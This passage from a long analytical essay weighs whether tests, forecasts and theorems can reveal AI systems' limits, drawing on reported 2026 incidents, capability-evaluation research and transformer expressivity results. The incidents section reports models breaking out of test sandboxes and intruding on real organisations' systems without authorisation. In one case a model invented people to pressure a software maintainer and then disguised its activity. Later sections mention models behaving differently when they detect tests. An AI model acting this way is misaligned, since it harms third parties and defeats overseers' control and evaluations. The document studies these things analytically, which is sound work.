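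His point about the order of events is weaker now, because a language model acquires broad abilities in pre-training and developers shape most of its behaviour afterwards. That is closer to the scenario he found unrealistic. His point about subtlety has held up better, since current models handle nuanced requests well. But this is evidence that they understand what people want, and Bengio worries that understanding may not be enough.

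### The incidents and warnings of 2026

Garfinkel complained that the arguments relied on toy examples, such as a machine that turns the world into paperclips. In July 2026, AI companies began to report real but much smaller cases of models going beyond what anyone had asked.

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems (Anthropic, 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). *Anthropic says its AI models hacked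 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs, that the earliest cases dated from April, and that two of the organisations had not noticed anything.

AISI found more cases when it ran one security exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. When someone challenged the model in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

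Ten in 122 is a far higher rate than three in 141,000, but the difference is weak evidence about the models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately connected them to the internet, switched off safeguards, and not told them to stay offline. AISI was also unsure when the model understood that it was acting in the real world. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, read the instructions and concluded that the models had taken the rules too literally and found loopholes, but had not broken them.

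These cases give some support to Bengio's statement C, because models pursued a goal by means that nobody had approved. The cases are not evidence that the models had goals of their own, such as survival, because the testers had asked them to break into something. The evidence on defences is mixed, since a human maintainer stopped the worst attempt but two organisations missed the intrusions. Supporters of the argument from ignorance can also cite the incidents. Anthropic said that companies test a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of".

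The people who run these companies have also given warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 about risks he thought needed serious attention but rejected "doomerism", according to RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026). In May, his colleague Jack Clark wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that slowing AI down would likely be good if the whole world could coordinate on it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI.

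It is hard to weigh such warnings. The people giving them know the technology well, and they seem to be speaking against their own interest when they warn about their own products. But the warnings can also attract investors and favourable rules. Bengio told Goldman that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good, and that competition encourages them to see their own work as beneficial. He called this motivated cognition and said he had been through it himself. Amodei and Clark also see large benefits as well as dangers, so even if we accept their warnings, AI's direction remains open.

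### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, sets out the best-known alternative. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. The phrase is meant as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Four stages lie between the two: a new capability, a product that uses it, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around it. Narayanan illustrated the last and slowest stage in a keynote talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). When electricity arrived, factory owners put electric generators where their steam engines had been, which did not work.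 Factories designed to deliver power wherever workers needed it took about 40 years to develop, and they also required new ways of training and hiring people. Narayanan expects a similar change with AI over a couple of decades.

Narayanan has some good evidence that impressive models don't change work at once. Hinton predicted about ten years ago that radiologists would be all but extinct within five years, but radiology employment has grown. Narayanan's team also measured models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters because an agent that is right 70% of the time may succeed every time on 70% of tasks, and a company can use it for those. But if it fails unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, a company can't safely leave it to work alone.

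If this is right, people can decide how to respond to AI without knowing its ultimate limits. Companies, courts and governments can step in at many points in the process, and many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. For example, even a highly capable AI system would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

But this judgement is about whether people can manage AI, and it leaves AI's direction largely open. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's social effects in three to five years were "anyone's guess", even if one considered only the spread of existing capabilities. Their example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 made predictions about AI up to 2026. They judged his technical predictions eerily accurate but his social ones mostly wrong in direction, and he conceded the point.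 In that case, predicting AI's capabilities well was not enough to predict its social effects, which poses a problem for step 1 of the argument from ignorance.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan said in July 2026 that the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a break with the past. Yet they also say that their thesis would still hold after self-improvement, because the outside obstacles would remain, and that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt it. That makes the thesis difficult to test against news of better models, so rapid change in the wider economy would be a fairer test.

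Narayanan and Kapoor have made at least two predictions that could fail sooner. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The writer Scott Alexander replied that there is no particular reason evolution would have brought human forecasting close to the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends much more on tools and training than on biology, and that some events are too unpredictable for extra computation to help. Both sides could be right, since a person with good tools may forecast elections almost as well as possible but fall far short of that in other fields.

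In July, Narayanan said that language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, and that AI creativity had a long way to go. This is hard to reconcile with the proofs of that autumn, at least in mathematics. But he also said that AI would advance fastest where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof. The framework can still hold despite his mistake, because it concerns how fast society changes.

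#### The objection from misuse

The economic argument is more convincing than the one about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about danger. He thinks AI's risks are unusual because even the developers don't expect them, and that this could justify governments keeping some products off the market.

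Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise. But they doubted that governments could keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, because models that anyone can download were only months behind the best ones, and AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require. They would rather make society resilient by paying people to report security flaws, protecting hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

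Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software has found security flaws at superhuman scale for years. Defenders had the same tools as attackers, knew their own systems better, and gained the advantage. The transition was still rough, and teenagers brought down major websites during it. Resilience also needs governments to pass laws, spend money and coordinate, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the US record on this underwhelming. They therefore argue only that people could manage the risks, not that people will.

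The July incidents also raise a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks lie in deployment, because these models did their damage during tests, in some cases before release. They could answer that connecting a model to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that the damage was modest. But on that definition, deployment can begin inside a laboratory, long before customers, courts or regulators can step in.

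#### Blunter dismissals

Others reject the warnings without offering much of a theory. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in early 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage with end-of-the-world stories. Such stories may well discourage investment, but that has no bearing on whether they are true. RealClearWorld argues that disruption is not collapse, and that desktop computers changed US federal employees' work in the 1980s without eliminating it. This is a reasonable precedent for how AI may affect office jobs, but a poor one for systems that act on their own.

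According to Goldman, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has said that today's AI systems do not pose catastrophic risks. Bengio could accept that claim because it covers only today's systems, while his formula is about systems that people might build within ten years.

### A dispute about history

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini offer an explanation of why these people can't agree. They divide the debate differently from most people, into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Transformationalists expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at a range of tasks, to transform society, whether they hope for paradise or fear extinction. Skeptics doubt that AI will have such an effect. Fisher and Severini leave aside whether the effect would be good or bad, because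 they think people first need to ask whether it will happen.

In their account, anyone with an opinion on this has to answer three questions, and science can't prove any of the answers:

1. Is intelligence possible outside biology, and would people recognise it?
2. How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
3. Will innovation keep accelerating, stay steady or stall?

On the second question, the inventor Ray Kurzweil extends a single trend from the Big Bang to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s, while the economist Daron Acemoglu declines to forecast more than ten years ahead. They could agree on all test results for current models and still disagree about how far ahead to look.

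The answer to the third question depends on whether innovations or bottlenecks, the obstacles to further innovation, multiply faster. Progress accelerates if innovations do and stalls if bottlenecks do. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, which supports the skeptics unless AI reverses the decline.

People often try to answer by fitting a curve to past progress, and the record is poor on both sides. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72% of people, whereas US use is now around 92%. The mathematics shows why this is so difficult. An S-curve with ceiling $L$, growth rate $k$ and midpoint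 $t_0$ has the form

$$\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}} \approx L\,e^{k(t-t_0)} \quad \text{when } t \text{ is well before } t_0$$

In its early stages, then, it looks just like exponential growth, and the data say almost nothing about where the ceiling is.

Temperament also seems to matter. Hinton said in 2023 that mood separates optimists from pessimists about AI, and attributed his own worries to being "mildly depressed".

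Fisher and Severini are persuasive about the second and third questions, but technical evidence has affected the first more than they expected. They quote Acemoglu's argument that a system trained on human behaviour will not do better than people. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that very hard to defend as a general rule. The proof is valid whether or not Claude is really intelligent, which philosophers can go on debating. If Claude had never got beyond school algebra, many transformationalists would presumably have changed their minds.

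Optimists and pessimists may hold their opinions because of their mood or the history books they have read, but which of them is right still depends on what AI systems can do. Fisher and Severini's findings are about opinions, so they don't refute the claim that AI's direction depends on its limits, which is step 1 of the argument from ignorance.

Step 1 does look incomplete, because how quickly societies adapt and whether bottlenecks elsewhere hold AI back are not limits of an AI system. Beliefs can also affect the outcome, because governments and companies that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, which may make it more likely. Two worlds with identical AI systems could therefore end up with different directions. A better version of step 1 is that direction depends on both the limits and how people respond to them. Learning the limits would then not usually be enough to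 judge the direction, though a low enough upper bound could still rule out the catastrophes that Bengio fears.

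## Whether tests can show what a system cannot do

People mostly look for the limits of what AI systems can do by testing them. They give a system a task, and if it fails, they conclude that it can't do the task. Whether that follows depends first on what "can" means.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Setting a model one task under one set of conditions can't reliably show whether it has an ability, because it may succeed without the ability or fail despite having it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, illustrates this with a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may get one vase right by luck, or get one wrong because the light is bad. Even if he gets every vase right, he may have memorised the answers, or he may be picking out the most battered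 vases when those happen to be the forgeries.

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. Bad light can worsen Kevin's performance without reducing his competence at judging vases.

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Philosophers call this a conditional analysis, and they have applied versions of it to human abilities since the early 20th century. The quotation marks are there because the proposal doesn't require a model to have intentions. A model counts as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that it is doing that task and not some other one. To check this, testers can change the input in two ways:

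- If they change something that matters to the task, the output should change.
- If they change something that doesn't matter, the output should stay the same.

Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and it should still answer 57 when the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the user first tells it to answer 57 whatever the question, it gives the right answer to 23 + 34 but still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24, so it isn't adding. A model can also try to add and fail, as when its answer is always one too high however the user words the question.

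The full definition adds the circumstances. A model $M$ can do a task $\varphi$ if there is at least one set of background conditions $B$ in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. Writing $r$ for the reliability we require, that is roughly

$$M \text{ can do } \varphi \iff \text{for some } B,\; P(\text{success} \mid \text{try}, B) \ge r$$

Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model, so the prompt, the tools and usually the scaffolding are background conditions. Success under one suitable set of conditions is enough to establish an ability. Their testing procedure also allows the verdict "not able", but only if the model fails under every set. Testers cannot try every set, and in practice they try a handful.

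A failed test therefore doesn't settle whether a model has an ability. The model may have tried under conditions that hid the ability, or it may not have tried. For example, developers use human ratings to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think this training mostly affects whether a model tries, because a little further training or a clever prompt can often undo it. They would discard a refusal instead of counting it as a failure. But if testers have to discard nearly every result, they learn very little about the ability.

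The analysis has some awkward cases. If training ensured that nothing could ever get a model to attempt hate speech, most of us would say that it couldn't produce any, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest counting only what the model could achieve through actions practically available to it. The check for trying also works badly for tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters. And it can't distinguish between two abilities that always lead to the same behaviour, such as "really" understanding a sentence and merely handling it correctly. This last limitation matters less here, because an attack that takes down a hospital's network does the same harm whether or not the attacking system understood anything.

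### Failures with other causes

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers mostly apply Chomsky's distinction to a language model's successes, asking whether it really has the ability, and seldom ask whether a model that fails has the ability anyway. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for overlooking factors that hurt a model's performance but aren't part of the ability the test is supposed to measure.

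In their clearest case, the researchers Hu and Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to the difference between "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". One method was to show a model both sentences and ask which is better. The other was to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities gave different results, and often better ones. Answering questions about grammar is an extra skill, and a person can speak perfect English without being able to explain the subjunctive. A tester who only asked the question would have underestimated some of the models.

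*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar result from a test of whether a model can track someone else's false belief. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format, but the probabilities it assigns to different story endings can still show that it tracks the belief.

Too little computation is another such factor. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model that had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about putting glow sticks into jars and needing larger jars. With few internal steps it preferred "jars", and with more steps it correctly switched to "glow sticks". Interference inside the network can also be a factor. Researchers have found small networks that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but were still hindered by answers memorised earlier in training.

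This line of thought can be abused, because an ingenious person can find an excuse for any failure. Webb and colleagues reported that language models were good at puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver has to change another string in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf think counting could explain why the models did worse. This excuse deserves much more weight than an untestable one, because researchers can give the models a tool for counting and see whether they still do worse with a shuffled alphabet.

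### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, like Yudkowsky and Soares. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they go further and argue that tests can establish lower bounds on a system's capabilities but never upper bounds. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out a model's full capabilities. A model may also pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task isn't clearly safe.

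Their main example is a benchmark that Meta released in 2024 to measure whether models can find and exploit flaws in small programs. In tests by Meta's researchers, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 5% on one group of tasks. The researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt computer security.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), two security researchers at Google, thought the test was unrealistically hard because the model had to answer immediately after seeing a program, without working through the problem first. They built scaffolding that let a model reason at length, use ordinary programming tools and correct its near misses. With this scaffolding, the same model scored 71% in a single attempt and 100% with ten attempts. These figures are average scores that include partial credit, although Barnett and Thiergart describe them as the share of flaws exploited.

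Glazunov and Brand also repeated the old set-up many times, which is what makes their results so useful:

| Model | Old set-up, 1 attempt | Old set-up, 20 attempts | New scaffolding, 1 attempt | New scaffolding, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

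In the old set-up, 20 attempts produced only partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected scores to level off near 50% no matter how many attempts were made. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked incapable of the task in that set-up, but its score was nearly perfect after 20 attempts with the new scaffolding.

The two weaker models gained much less, but this did not show that they had reached their limits, because the instructions had never mentioned that there was a flaw to find. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence about the flaw, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 26% to 72%, and they expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve too.

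That example is extreme, though. Meta's benchmark had a second group of tasks, and Glazunov and Brand found an unintended easy solution to some of them. After they removed it, the new scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only from 26% to 32% in a single attempt, and from 32% to 55% with 20 attempts. The comparisons of 2026 mostly found that changing a scaffold that already worked had small effects. So a failed test can greatly understate what a model can do, but we shouldn't assume that it usually does.

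#### When the scores stop rising

More recent evidence concerns how much computation a model can use in a test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a score that is still rising when testers stop as "a lower bound, not the ceiling". No model finished one of its exercises, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. The institute also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing a security task that takes a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it could complete tasks of about 4 hours at the same success rate. Longer tasks use more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those matter most to someone looking for an upper bound.

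If the score stops rising as the model gets more tokens, there is stronger evidence of a limit. On HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that the test itself can also cause a plateau, for example through a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of long texts. They deliberately kept their own methods simple, so someone using better ones might get higher scores. A plateau is therefore good evidence that the model didn't just run out of tokens, but weaker evidence that nothing else was holding it back.

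#### The exception for misuse

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception to their claim. To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, testers only need to know what criminals could get it to do, not everything it could do. Testers can have advantages over criminals, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the chance to train it further on the dangerous task. If testers still can't get the model to do the task, a less well-equipped amateur probably can't either.

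Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers in 2024 were good enough for this, and point out that the testers' advantage shrinks if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. A hostile state might also be better than the testers at drawing out what a model can do. Still, what testers can draw out is a usable upper bound for many decisions, though it applies only to a particular group of people with a particular model. There is no such bound for a system that pursues its own aims, because it might use abilities that no human has found a way to bring out.

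#### Successes also need checking

Barnett and Thiergart call a success conclusive evidence of a capability, but it is conclusive only if testers have ruled out the kinds of coincidence that worried Harding and Sharadin. BERT, a language model from 2018, did well on tests of logical inference largely by using crude rules, such as assuming that a conclusion follows if it shares enough words with the premises. It did worse once researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 had largely memorised a public collection of questions about cause and effect, so its high score on them was weak evidence of its reasoning ability. Testers can establish a lower bound on a system's capabilities more easily than an upper bound, but doing so still takes some work.

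### A different model on the same test

Unlike the Meta benchmark case, where only the set-up changed, the case AISI reported on December 1, 2026 involved a change of model. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. The network had no deliberately planted way in.

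Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. The median cost of a success was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Nobody succeeds 23 times out of 23 by luck at something this hard, so the result is a solid lower bound on what the models can do under the test's conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was actively defending the network, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected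 organisation. However, AISI said that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve on these results.

We can learn less from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures than from the Astra models' successes, which showed that a language model could do the task. Sol most likely failed because of its own limits, though better scaffolding might conceivably have got it through. GPT-4 Turbo's failures in the spring of 2024 looked much the same until somebody changed the set-up. Anyone who had taken Sol's failures as a limit of language models in general would have been wrong by December.

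In November 2024, AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, which showed developers how to argue that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. Nobody could honestly make that argument about either Astra model.

### How much a failed test should count

Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed test can't prove a capability absent. It can still make the capability less likely, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the amount. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a model has some capability. Your test misses the capability half the time when it is there, and a model without it always fails. Writing $C$ for "the model has the capability" and $F$ for "the model failed the test",

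$$P(C \mid F) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 1} \approx 0.18$$

Among 100 models like this one, 30 would have the capability, and 15 of those would fail the test anyway. The 70 without it would all fail. So 15 of the 85 models that fail, or about 18%, would have the capability.

How much you learn from three failures depends on why a capable model would fail. If the tests are independent, meaning that a miss on one doesn't make a miss on the next more likely, all three will miss the capability one time in eight. The chance that the model has the capability then falls to about 5%. But if the tests all miss it for the same reason, such as not providing a tool the model needs, a capable model that fails the first test will certainly fail the other two, so you learn nothing from running them.

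| Result | Chance that a capable model fails every test | Remaining chance of the capability |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | – | 30% |
| One failure | 50% | 18% |
| Three independent failures | 12.5% | 5% |
| Three failures with the same cause | 50% | 18% |
| Three failures with a partly shared cause | 24% | 9% |

The last row is probably the most realistic. It assumes a 20% chance that an obstacle common to all the tests hides the capability, and that the tests' other misses are independent. A thousand tests that found nothing would still leave about an 8% chance that the system has the capability. To lower that chance further, you would need a test without the shared obstacle.

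In Glazunov and Brand's results, GPT-4 Turbo made 20 attempts in the old set-up without fully solving a task, even though it had the capability. Someone who initially put the chance that it had the capability at 30%, and treated the attempts as independent tests that would each miss it half the time, would have lowered that chance to about one in 2.4 million.

In practice, testers don't know the figures that go into the formula. If a test misses the capability 10% of the time, one failure lowers the chance that the system has it from 30% to about 4%, but if the test misses it 90% of the time, the chance falls only to 28%. Testers can estimate the miss rate by running the test on models already known to have the capability. They can also check how many tasks they would have marked as failures had they stopped sooner. About 8% of AISI's narrower security tasks were solved only with budgets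 of 10 million tokens or more.

The starting probability is just as uncertain. Someone who can only place it between 10% and 90% will, after three independent failures, have a range of about 1% to 53%. That range is considerably narrower, but still wide enough for substantial disagreement.

#### Making tests different in kind

Testers who want to support the claim that a capability is absent should therefore change whatever might have caused the earlier failures. They can raise the budget, reword the task, replace the scaffolding or bring in another team with different habits. A small amount of further training is especially useful. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a model that learns a task after very little extra training probably had the ability already. By the same reasoning, a model that still fails after such training is more likely to lack the ability than one that has failed with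 another prompt.

That works only where people have examples to train on. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has examples of abilities beyond the human level, such as finding a type of security flaw that no person has thought of. Looking inside the model would be a more radical kind of test (see "What evidence would be needed, and how to act before it arrives"). Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which could spoil many tests at once. OpenAI's safety document, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

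The difference between 5% and 18% can change a decision. Suppose a precaution costs one-tenth of the loss it would avert if the model had the capability. It is worth taking only when the chance of the capability is above 10%. You could reasonably drop it after three independent failures (5%), but it would still be worth taking after three failures with the same cause (18%). A company that reports "the model failed three tests" has not given readers enough information to tell which case applies.

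Tests can therefore provide evidence, sometimes quite strong, that a particular model cannot do a well-defined task. Step 2 of the argument from ignorance is too pessimistic if it means that tests provide no evidence about limits. But the argument mostly concerns models not yet built, and even excellent tests of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have established the limits of GPT-6 Astra. Extending a result to future models requires a forecast, for instance from the simpler skills that may appear before a dangerous one (see "Whether trends and expert forecasts can fill the gap").

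### Capabilities that nobody has tested

A lack of proof that a system can't do something doesn't make it likely that it can. If nobody runs a test, the probability stays the same. For example, few people have checked whether their chatbot can predict lottery numbers, but that is no reason to suspect that it can. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that people can too easily read human abilities into a model, and can also dismiss an ability because the model doesn't exercise it in a human way. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the second error "anthropodenial" when people made it about animals.

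The starting probability has to come from other evidence, such as what the model does on related tasks, what was in its training data and whether anyone has managed the task by similar means. The results from Zero Energy justify a high starting probability that the Astra models can break into a badly defended network, even before anyone tests them on that particular network. There is far less evidence about whether a model could invent a type of weapon that no expert has imagined, and people's estimates will differ by a large factor.

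Many frightening scenarios also require several capabilities at once. If a scenario requires five, and each has a 50% chance of being present, the chance of all five is about 3% if they are independent, but 50% if they always occur together. A general improvement in a model may well bring several of them at once. Someone who multiplies the five chances to reassure people is treating related outcomes as independent, which is the same mistake as counting 20 repeats of one test as 20 tests.

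Even a precaution against a grave harm needs some positive reason to take that harm seriously. The lack of a test is not such a reason, though it may be a good reason to run one.

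## What mathematics says about the limits of AI

A theorem can cover every system of a certain kind, including systems nobody has built, which no test can do. If someone proved that language models of a given design will never manage a dangerous task, we would have the upper bound on their abilities that failed tests can't provide. Mathematicians have proved limits on language models, but the best-known one stopped mattering much once developers let the models write out their intermediate steps.

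### The one-way streets problem

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token can draw information from the tokens before it, and all the tokens are processed in parallel. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a longer text adds parallel computation within each layer but does not add sequential steps.

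That matters for problems in which each step depends on the one before. One example is working out whether a driver can get from the station to the museum in a city where every street is one-way, a problem computer scientists call directed graph connectivity. A model that followed one street per layer could only check places up to 100 streets away with 100 layers. Better methods join known routes together and double the reach in each round, but nobody has found one that needs only a fixed number of rounds for maps of every size.

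*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results that make this precise. It compares transformers with circuits, networks of simple gates that turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs yes when more than half of its inputs are yes. The number of gates may grow with the input length $n$, but no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. TC0 includes nontrivial problems such as adding and multiplying long numbers.

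A transformer that has to answer immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in TC0, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Researchers proved this by rebuilding each layer from a few levels of gates. The number of layers doesn't grow with the input, so the depth of the circuit doesn't either. The proof holds even if the model calculates with numbers that get slightly longer as the input does. If their length stays constant, the model can solve only a smaller class of problems.

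Directed connectivity is very probably outside TC0. If so, the whole method is limited, whatever the weights or training data, and extra layers would only raise the map size at which the model starts to fail. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) notes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed at reasoning problems that researchers had based on such results.

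### What intermediate steps change

If the model can write before it answers, it can list the station, then a junction it can reach from there by one street, then a junction one street from either of those, and so on until it lists the museum or has nothing new to add. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, and it runs through all its layers again to produce the next one. It therefore gets the extra rounds from writing more text rather than from having more layers.

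Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. They used the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a long tape and can compute anything an ordinary computer can. For an input of length $n$ and about $t$ steps, they proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{TIME}(t^2 + n^2)$$

ignoring logarithmic factors on the right. Here $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t$ steps, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ is the set that some transformer can solve with about $t$ intermediate tokens. If $t$ is a fixed power of $n$, then $t^2 + n^2$ grows no faster than another fixed power. So transformers with polynomially many intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

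The left-hand half is the surprising one, because a transformer has no tape. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain how it manages without. For every step of the machine, the model writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. To find out which symbol the machine is now looking at, the model does three things:

1. It adds up all the moves so far, which gives the machine's position.
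2. It finds the last time the machine was at that position.
3. It looks up the symbol that the machine wrote there.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve | One-way streets problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | No, on the usual assumptions |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems in TC0 | No, on the usual assumptions |
| About $n$ | At least what a Turing machine can do in about $n$ steps | Not settled |
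| About $n^2$ | At least what a Turing machine can do in about $n^2$ steps | Yes |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P | Yes |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can | Yes |

For a map that takes 1,000 tokens to describe, $n^2$ is a million tokens. In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal thought running a large model for a polynomial number of steps was probably impractical. McFadyen and colleagues have since given models an extended budget of 10 million tokens on FrontierMath.

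The same thing happens in experiments. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on four tasks with and without intermediate steps. One task, a kind of addition, is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest version. The other three seem to require one step after another, like tracking five cups while someone shuffles them. For these, a few layers were enough when the models used intermediate steps, but without them the models needed a great many layers or failed altogether.

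The exact match with P assumes that text can grow without limit and that attention takes a simplified form, in which a token draws equally on its best matches and ignores everything else. Real models have a maximum text length, such as 256,000 tokens. Later work has removed some of these conditions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with the form of attention used in practice can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much text they generate. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that very low-precision numbers are enough, although the transformer needs a few more layers each time the length of the calculation doubles.

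"Can" here also means only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. The upper bounds don't have this weakness, because they cover all possible weights, but they concern inputs that grow without end. For maps of at most 50 streets, a large enough model could store every answer. No theorem of this type excludes a task of fixed size, such as breaking into one particular hospital's network.

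The theorem about immediate answers is as true as it was in 2023, and it still matters for systems that have to respond without intermediate steps. But we can learn little from it about models that write millions of tokens before answering.

### Rice's theorem

With unlimited steps, a transformer can compute anything a computer can, so its only limits are those of computation. The most famous, proved by Turing, is that no procedure can always tell whether a program will finish. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do.

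Rice's theorem is about properties of behaviour, which depend only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs. "Never prints the password" is such a property, but "is under 100 lines long" is not. If some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

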